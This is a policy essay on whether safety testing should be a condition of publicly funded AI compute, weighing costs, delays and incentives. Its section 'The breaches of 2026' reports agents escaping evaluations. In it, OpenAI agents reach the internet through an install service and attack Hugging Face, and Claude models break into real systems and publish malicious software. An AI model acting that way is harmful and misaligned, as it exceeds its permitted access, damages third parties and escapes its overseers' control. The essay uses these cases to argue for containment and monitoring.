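Biology provides a more worrying example. After the anthrax attacks of 2001, the United States passed laws that restricted who could work with dangerous pathogens and added many procedures. Elizabeth Casman and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University studied the effects. Scientific American's *Post-Patriot Act Pathogen Research* reports that the number of papers per million dollars of funding fell from 17 to three for anthrax and from 14 to six for Ebola. It did not fall for a comparison bacterium.

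The laws may not explain the whole fall. The government also increased funding for this research, and new money can pay for secure laboratories years before it leads to papers. The laws also regulated daily work with live pathogens, which burdens researchers much more than one test at the end of a project would. Still, Discover attributed much of the extra cost to exhaustive record-keeping, which a testing rule could also require.

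Stanford University has tried something much closer to a condition on public compute. Since 2020, its institute for human-centred AI has required researchers to complete an ethics review before they receive a grant. Applicants write roughly a page on how their work could harm society and what they will do about it, and a panel of academics responds. *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) describes the first 41 proposals. The panel asked for a further response from all six large projects and ten of the 35 small ones, and eventually supported every project.

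In a survey of the small projects' leaders, 58% of respondents said the review had influenced their design, and all were willing to go through it again. But a third of the leaders did not respond, and the survey could not reach anyone the review had deterred from applying. In interviews, nearly all the researchers said they would not have time for a more burdensome process. One researcher could not act on the panel's advice because data collection had already ended.

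Researchers probably accept the Stanford review because it is light, so its popularity is weak evidence that they would accept a month of testing. As for projects that rules might keep from being proposed, Discover reported that the pathogen laws did not seem to deter new scientists. But those scientists were entering a field with growing budgets, whereas a group that only wants to fine-tune a translation model can easily choose another project.

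By November 2024, the Stanford panel had reviewed over 160 proposals worth more than $67 million. Stanford HAI (2024) reported a risk of deliberate misuse in 61% of projects. A compute programme that required a full test whenever someone could imagine misuse would therefore have to test most of its projects.

The panel's founders worried about running out of reviewers. One of them, David Magnus, said in Stanford University's *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts* that reviewing 35 or 40 proposals was very different from reviewing 400 or 4,000. The EU has managed ethics review on that larger scale. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts* (Buljan, Pina and Marušić, 2021) analysed data on 4,936 proposals from four years of EU research funding. But those reviewers read documents, and far fewer people can run a tampering test.

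### A 30-day test in a six-month allocation

If a 30-day test has to finish before a project's compute allocation ends, it takes up about one-sixth of the time in a six-month allocation, the length in the NAIRR Pilot's first call. Under the later twelve-month terms, it takes up about one-twelfth.

A group loses more time if it wants to be able to repair its model. If retraining without the dangerous data takes 40 days and a shorter second test takes ten, the group has to hand over its model for testing on day 100. It gives up 80 of its 180 days, or 44%, even if the model then passes. Those 80 days would be 22% of a twelve-month allocation.

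If the test starts only when the allocation ends, the group can train until day 180 and gets the result on day 210. If the model passes, the group has lost a month. If it fails, the group has no machine to fix the problem on and has to apply again. With the six-month wait that Martins complained about at EuroHPC, it could not start retraining until day 390 and would finish the second test on day 440, more than eight months after its original allocation ended.

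He suggested automatic renewal for projects that are going well. Automatic renewal for repairs would let the group finish on day 260 instead.

Much of this loss comes from the allocation's end date rather than a shortage of GPUs. The computing centre can give the group's share of the machine to someone else during the test, so the programme could pause the allocation and move its end date back by 30 days at little cost, as long as the centre can schedule the remaining hours later.

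### One hundred projects

Suppose a programme supports 100 projects in a year. Ninety fine-tune existing models, eight train small ones from scratch, and two produce models above the capability threshold. A full test takes 30 days and costs $50,000, of which about $8,000 is for computing and most of the rest is for specialists. A quick screen takes a day and costs $500. All these numbers are invented except the computing figure.

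| | Full test for all 100 | Screen for all, full test for two |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $5 million | $150,000 |
| Delay, added up across projects | 3,000 days | 160 days |
| Full-time testing teams needed | 9 | 1 |
| Harmless models wrongly failed, at a 5% error rate | About 5 | Probably none |

Training the smaller Tower model took 580 GPU hours, which would cost about $1,500. For a project of that size, the full test would cost more than 30 times as much as the training. The shortage of testers could be a bigger problem than the expense. If the programme could find only four teams, they would test 48 models a year, and the other 52 groups would still be waiting when the next year's models arrived.

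Testing every model could still be worth the extra $4.85 million if the screen missed a dangerous one. If one of the other 98 models were dangerous and the full test had a 60% chance of catching it, testing them all would pay for itself when releasing that model would cause more than about $8 million in net harm. If there were only a one-in-ten chance that such a model existed, the threshold would be about $81 million. Both figures leave out the harm from delaying releases and from wrongly failing safe models. A serious cyberattack can do that much damage, so a funder that doesn't trust its screen can't reject universal testing just because it costs $5 million. But it may gain more from improving the screen than from adding eight testing teams.

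### Moving the cost away from the group

The most direct remedy is for the programme to pay for the tests and choose the tester. This stops a group from looking for a lenient tester and gives the programme a reason not to order unnecessary tests. The money would probably come from the same budget as the computing time. At $2.50 per GPU hour, $150,000 would buy 60,000 hours, which a large programme could spare. Testing all 100 models would take the equivalent of two million GPU hours, a quarter of what EuroHPC's four Grand Challenge winners shared.

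A central reserve of computing time for repairs can be smaller than the total that groups would hold separately. If each group has to hold back 40 days in case its model fails, 100 groups lose 4,000 days of work between them. With only two models going through the full test, the programme would need to reserve time for at most two repairs.

Shared tools can reduce the cost of testing. The UK AI Security Institute publishes Inspect, a software framework for running evaluations, and other researchers already build on it, as in *AstaBench* (2025), a set of tests for AI systems that help with science. Hugging Face argues that sharing detailed results would save even more, because laboratories, academics and auditors keep paying to run the same tests on the same models. Many of the 90 fine-tuning projects would start from the same few models. If testers had already examined one of those models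 thoroughly, they could concentrate on what each group's data had added.

Researchers have shortened some question-and-answer benchmarks enough to reduce the computing they need by a factor of 100 to 200 while keeping nearly the same ranking of models. For tests of agents, the reduction is only a factor of about 2 to 3.5. Shortened tests are better suited to screening than to a final decision, because a ranking doesn't establish whether a model is above a fixed threshold.

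A rule that allows release when testers miss their deadline would protect groups from an indefinite wait, but its effect depends on how often testers are late. *Is Your Ethics Committee Efficient?* examined 264 studies at a Thai university and found that 49% took longer than the 60-day target to get approval, partly because some researchers were slow to reply. If a testing body missed its deadline as often, almost half the models sent for full testing could be released without a result. A group could even benefit from answering the testers slowly, since a missed deadline would allow it to release its model.

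Release by default therefore makes most sense for models that have passed the screen. For the two that need a full test, the programme could start counting time towards the deadline only once the testers have everything they asked for, and allow one extension if they name a specific concern. If they miss the second deadline, the programme could pay for a hosted release until they finish, since it would be responsible for the delay.

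An outright exemption for small projects would cost nothing to run, but it would also cover genome models like Evo. The programme would therefore have to define "small" by the screen's results as well as by GPU hours.

### Universities and the $500 million limit

The main federal proposals of 2026 would exempt universities and most start-ups. Broadband Breakfast reported that Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to hire licensed auditors every six months. These developers could also face fines of up to $1 million per violation per day.

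Requiring safety tests as a condition of using public compute could instead put the burden on the developers with the least money. A company with $400 million in revenue could train a model on its own machines and publish the weights untested, while a department with four GPUs that trained a much weaker model on public compute would have to test it first. A start-up that disliked the condition could use its investors' money to rent computing time from a cloud provider. Most academic AI researchers have no budget for that, so they would have little choice but to accept the condition.

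How unfair the testing condition is to small developers depends on what it requires of them. Revenue limits make sense mainly because small developers can't afford auditors and compliance staff. That reason is much weaker if the programme pays for the test, pauses deadlines during testing and reserves computing time for repairs. In the example, 98 of the 100 groups would wait one day for a screen. The other two would be delayed by a month and might not be able to release their models, but they would not face repeated audits or daily fines. The June draft would give the federal testing centre new funding, and Congress could help pay for this support by setting aside part of that money for publicly trained models.

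If nobody provides that money, a university group would have to pay for a test that Congress does not plan to require of the company with $400 million.

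## Whether irreversible release is the strongest reason for a condition

Suppose the university group and the company with $400 million in revenue publish the weights of equally capable models. Neither can get them back, so irreversibility gives the state the same reason to test both. A state that tests only the university's model needs another reason.

People could offer at least five reasons for attaching a safety test to public compute. A reason justifies this particular condition only if it explains both why the test covers open weights rather than hosted models and why it covers public compute rather than private machines, and none of the five does.

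| Reason | Does it single out open weights? | Does it single out public compute? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can undo a release | Yes | No |
| The state shares responsibility for what it subsidises | No | Yes |
| The allocation agreement gives the state a way to enforce a test | No | Mostly, though grants and other state benefits also come with agreements |
| Models can do harm before release | No | No |
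| Governments need to know what models can do | No, since open weights are easier to examine than closed ones | No |

### Irreversibility and subsidy

People who cite irreversibility as a reason for testing usually want a rule that covers every developer. The NTIA, a technology policy agency in the US Commerce Department, recommended that the federal government define which powerful models need testing before their weights become widely available, but did not link this to public compute. Özcan and colleagues object that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. A condition on public compute would do little to prevent this, because companies train the most capable open models on their own machines. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that mandatory reviews also need a ban on models that fail,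 though it acknowledges that many people think such a ban would be unenforceable.

The argument from subsidy has the opposite problem, because it applies equally to open and closed models. If two groups receive the same allocation and one publishes its weights while the other sells access to a chatbot, the state has paid for both models and shares responsibility for the harm either one causes.

An early proposal for conditions on NAIRR was based mainly on the size of the subsidy. In *Comments on the interim report of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, Heim and Anderljung (2022) recommended that projects face more review as they receive more compute. Small projects would describe their plans and sign a code of conduct, and NAIRR would make spot checks. The largest might need outside audits or red-teaming. These requirements would not depend on whether a group planned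 to publish its weights. Where publication seemed risky, NAIRR could host the model as a service for other researchers.

In *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review*, Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues suggested similar tiers for Britain's AI Research Resource. They also wanted the government to explore extending oversight beyond public machines by requiring companies to report their largest training runs, and possibly to apply for licences later.

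The case for requiring a safety check is stronger when release is irreversible and the model is publicly subsidised than when only one of these is true. The terms of a compute allocation can give the funder a right to withdraw a hosted model, but with open weights the funder's last chance to act is before release. A state that helps build a model nobody can withdraw therefore has a particular reason to check it before release.

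The combined argument fails if either part does. Someone who thinks the state is no more responsible for a model than for crimes committed on its motorways should prefer a law covering all developers, or no test. Someone who thinks withdrawing a hosted model rarely prevents much harm should want the programme to test hosted models too. Even if both parts hold, a particular model may be too harmless, or too similar to existing ones, to be worth testing.

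### A contract instead of a law

A government that wanted to test every open model might start with those trained on public compute because it could enforce the tests through allocation agreements. The ability to enforce a test is not in itself a reason to require one.

A general licensing law would face legal problems in the United States. Vagle (2026) writes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is unclear whether weights count as speech, and that any licensing system should include free-speech protections either way. An allocation agreement is simpler because a group can decline it and train its model elsewhere.

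The US Constitution also limits what the government can demand in return for money. In 2013, the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not require health organisations to adopt an official position on prostitution to receive funding. The court distinguished between conditions on what the money pays for and attempts to control what recipients say outside the funded programme. Requiring a test of the model trained under the allocation looks like the first, but a rule covering every model the group later publishes would be much easier to challenge.

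### The breaches of 2026

Testing a model at release cannot prevent harm it does earlier, and two companies disclosed such harm in 2026.

The behaviour that led to the break-in at Hugging Face began while OpenAI was still training its models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 12 May an agent used an internal service that lets models install software to leave a note asking other agents for a missing file. Two weeks later, an agent used the same service to reach the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, but that the staff on call decided they did not need to stop the evaluation.

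Agents began running commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own evaluation on 20 July. About 700 agents took part in the attack over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

The model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so a requirement to test models before release would never have applied to it.

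OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, the earliest in April, in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they had a live connection because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular. One model published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

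These models were running without the filters and monitoring that Anthropic adds before general release, which Anthropic says would have blocked the attacks. A tampering test deliberately removes safeguards, so a funder that orders one for a capable hacking model could cause the kind of accident it is trying to prevent. This is especially true if a university runs the test with weaker isolation than OpenAI had.

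The breaches support a different condition, one that would apply from the start of the training run. A programme could require groups to check every network connection, monitor agents while they work, and name someone with the authority to stop a run. As the decision of 27 June showed, an alert achieves little if the person who receives it lets the work continue. Computing centres control their own networks, so they could do part of this themselves. But OpenAI's agents got out through a service for installing software, and scientific machines often need a similar service.

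Few public projects would need such precautions. A model that answers questions about crop disease cannot break into computer systems, though a large general model trained to use a computer might.

Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* concludes from the Hugging Face breach that AI risks do not divide neatly between open and closed models. This is true of how the harm began, since both companies keep their leading models' weights private. Whether the weights are public matters more once someone tries to stop the harm. OpenAI could halt its evaluations and quarantine the model's weights. If criminals had run the same model from published weights, nobody could have shut down and quarantined every copy. OpenAI expects open models to reach comparable abilities soon, so a programme that trained hacking agents would need containment during the project as well as a test before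 release.

### What governments want to know

Governments also want tests because they need to know what AI can do. This reason applies at least as strongly to closed models, which are usually more capable, and to private training runs, which are usually larger. A government that tested only publicly trained models would learn little about the most capable ones.

Evaluators can also examine an open-weight model after release without anyone's permission. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that US government evaluators did this with two Chinese models. They judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the frontier in May 2026, and later called GLM-5.2 "probably the most capable open-weight AI model" at its release. Closed models are harder to study because testers depend on the developer for access.

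The government's need for information alone therefore justifies requiring a report more easily than it justifies a condition on release. If a group published its weights and sent the programme its test results a week later, the government would learn almost as much. Early results are more useful if they give hospitals or software companies time to prepare, but a government could ask for them a month before release without having the power to block it. The UK government has promised its AI Security Institute dedicated computing time, which the institute can use to test models no matter who trained them.

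### Keeping the weights closed

A condition that applies only to open weights gives developers a reason not to publish them. None of the main public compute programmes requires a safety test before release, so nobody has measured how much such a condition would discourage publication.

Developers of government-backed models currently prefer to publish their weights. In *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, Chavez (2026) counted 50 language-model projects backed by governments outside the United States and China. Forty-three had released their weights in some form or announced plans to, and only three were clearly closed. Not all of the projects used public compute, but the figures suggest that most teams would need a fairly strong reason to keep a model private.

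A bad test result can be a reason to withhold a model's weights. Chavez describes how Meta, long a leading publisher of open weights, reviewed its Muse Spark model before adding safeguards and found chemical and biological abilities above its own "high risk" threshold. Meta's AI chief said the model was "not suitable for open sourcing" in its current form. This may be the kind of decision that testing before release is meant to produce, though Meta could also have commercial reasons to keep its best model private.

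The incentive depends on what the programme already requires. Under EuroHPC's general terms, a start-up could avoid a test by selling access to its model instead of publishing it. The winners of the Large AI Grand Challenge could have avoided one by publishing only their research findings. In both cases, the test would make open release less attractive.

If a programme required groups to publish their weights, they could no longer avoid the test by withholding them, because they would have to pass it to meet that requirement. In *Computing Commons*, Davies and Vipra (2025) give a separate reason to consider conditions on users. They worry that private companies will capture the benefits of public spending on compute, and a duty to publish would make that harder.

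But if a duty to publish has an exception for dangerous models, a start-up that wants to keep its model private might be happy to fail the safety tests. It could choose a low threshold for danger, or make little effort to remove a dangerous ability. The programme would have to choose the testers itself and discourage failure, for example by requiring the start-up to give vetted researchers access at its own expense if the model fails.

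Another way to remove the incentive is to test hosted models as well. With the earlier invented numbers, though, this cost more than the harm it prevented. A programme could test only the hosted models above a capability threshold, which could cause more harm.

### Paying for private computing

Some groups might leave the programme, which would be expensive for a large project. At $2.50 per GPU hour, the main training run for Apertus would have cost more than $15 million. Heim and Anderljung cite an estimate of $9 million to $23 million for training PaLM, a large Google language model from 2022.

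Small projects could leave the programme much more easily. Training Evo, the genome model, would cost less than $22,500, so a biology group that had to pay $50,000 for a full test would save money by renting its own GPUs. Even a group without a cloud budget could probably cover the rental from an ordinary research grant. The programme could remove that incentive by paying for the test, but a group that expected its model to fail would still have reason to leave.

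There is only indirect evidence that researchers would pay to avoid a condition. The US Department of Energy probably would not keep offering proprietary allocations if no company would pay for privacy, but most companies value avoiding publication more than avoiding a month of testing.

The effect on safety depends on which projects leave the programme. With the invented numbers used earlier, testing every open-weight model would still be worthwhile if safe and dangerous projects left at the same rate. If only dangerous projects left, it would stop being worthwhile once about a third of them had gone. A quick screen would remain worthwhile until more than nine-tenths of them had gone, and it would also give harmless projects little reason to leave.

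A programme can prevent some of these ways of avoiding the test. Davies and Vipra count vouchers for commercial cloud services as public compute, and India provides them as part of its national AI programme. If a funder applied its condition only to state-owned machines, a group could use vouchers to train a model with public money and still avoid the test. The condition should therefore depend on who pays for the computing time. The reporting rules that Whittlestone and colleagues suggest could catch very large private runs, but their threshold would be far too high to cover Evo.

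### Starting from a foreign model

Groups can also avoid most of the cost of training by fine-tuning someone else's published model. Many government-backed projects already do this for reasons unrelated to safety tests. Of the 40 projects in Chavez's count that disclosed how they built their models, 23 started wholly or partly from an existing one, most often Meta's Llama. Alibaba's Qwen appeared in only one project before 2025, then in one new project every quarter that year, including K2-Think, a reasoning model from the United Arab Emirates.

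A testing condition could push more groups in this direction, because fine-tuning often takes so little compute that they could do it without an allocation. The condition would still apply if they used public compute.

Programmes that exist partly to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers would make less progress towards that aim even if the fine-tuned models were safe. Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* warns that Europe would exchange one dependency for another if it adopted Chinese open-weight models uncritically. Requiring groups to publish their weights would not solve this, because a group could meet the requirement with a lightly modified Qwen. A funder that wanted independent models would have to reserve some of its compute for projects that train from scratch, and pay for their tests.

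Foreign models may also become harder to get. Thorbecke reports in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* that China proposed new export controls that worried foreign users of its models, though it was not cutting off access at the time. Chavez sees signs that Meta and Alibaba are becoming less willing to publish their best weights. If they publish less, it will be harder for groups to avoid a test by starting from someone else's model. Models that public projects train from scratch will then also make up a larger share of the models that anyone can download, including people who want to misuse them.
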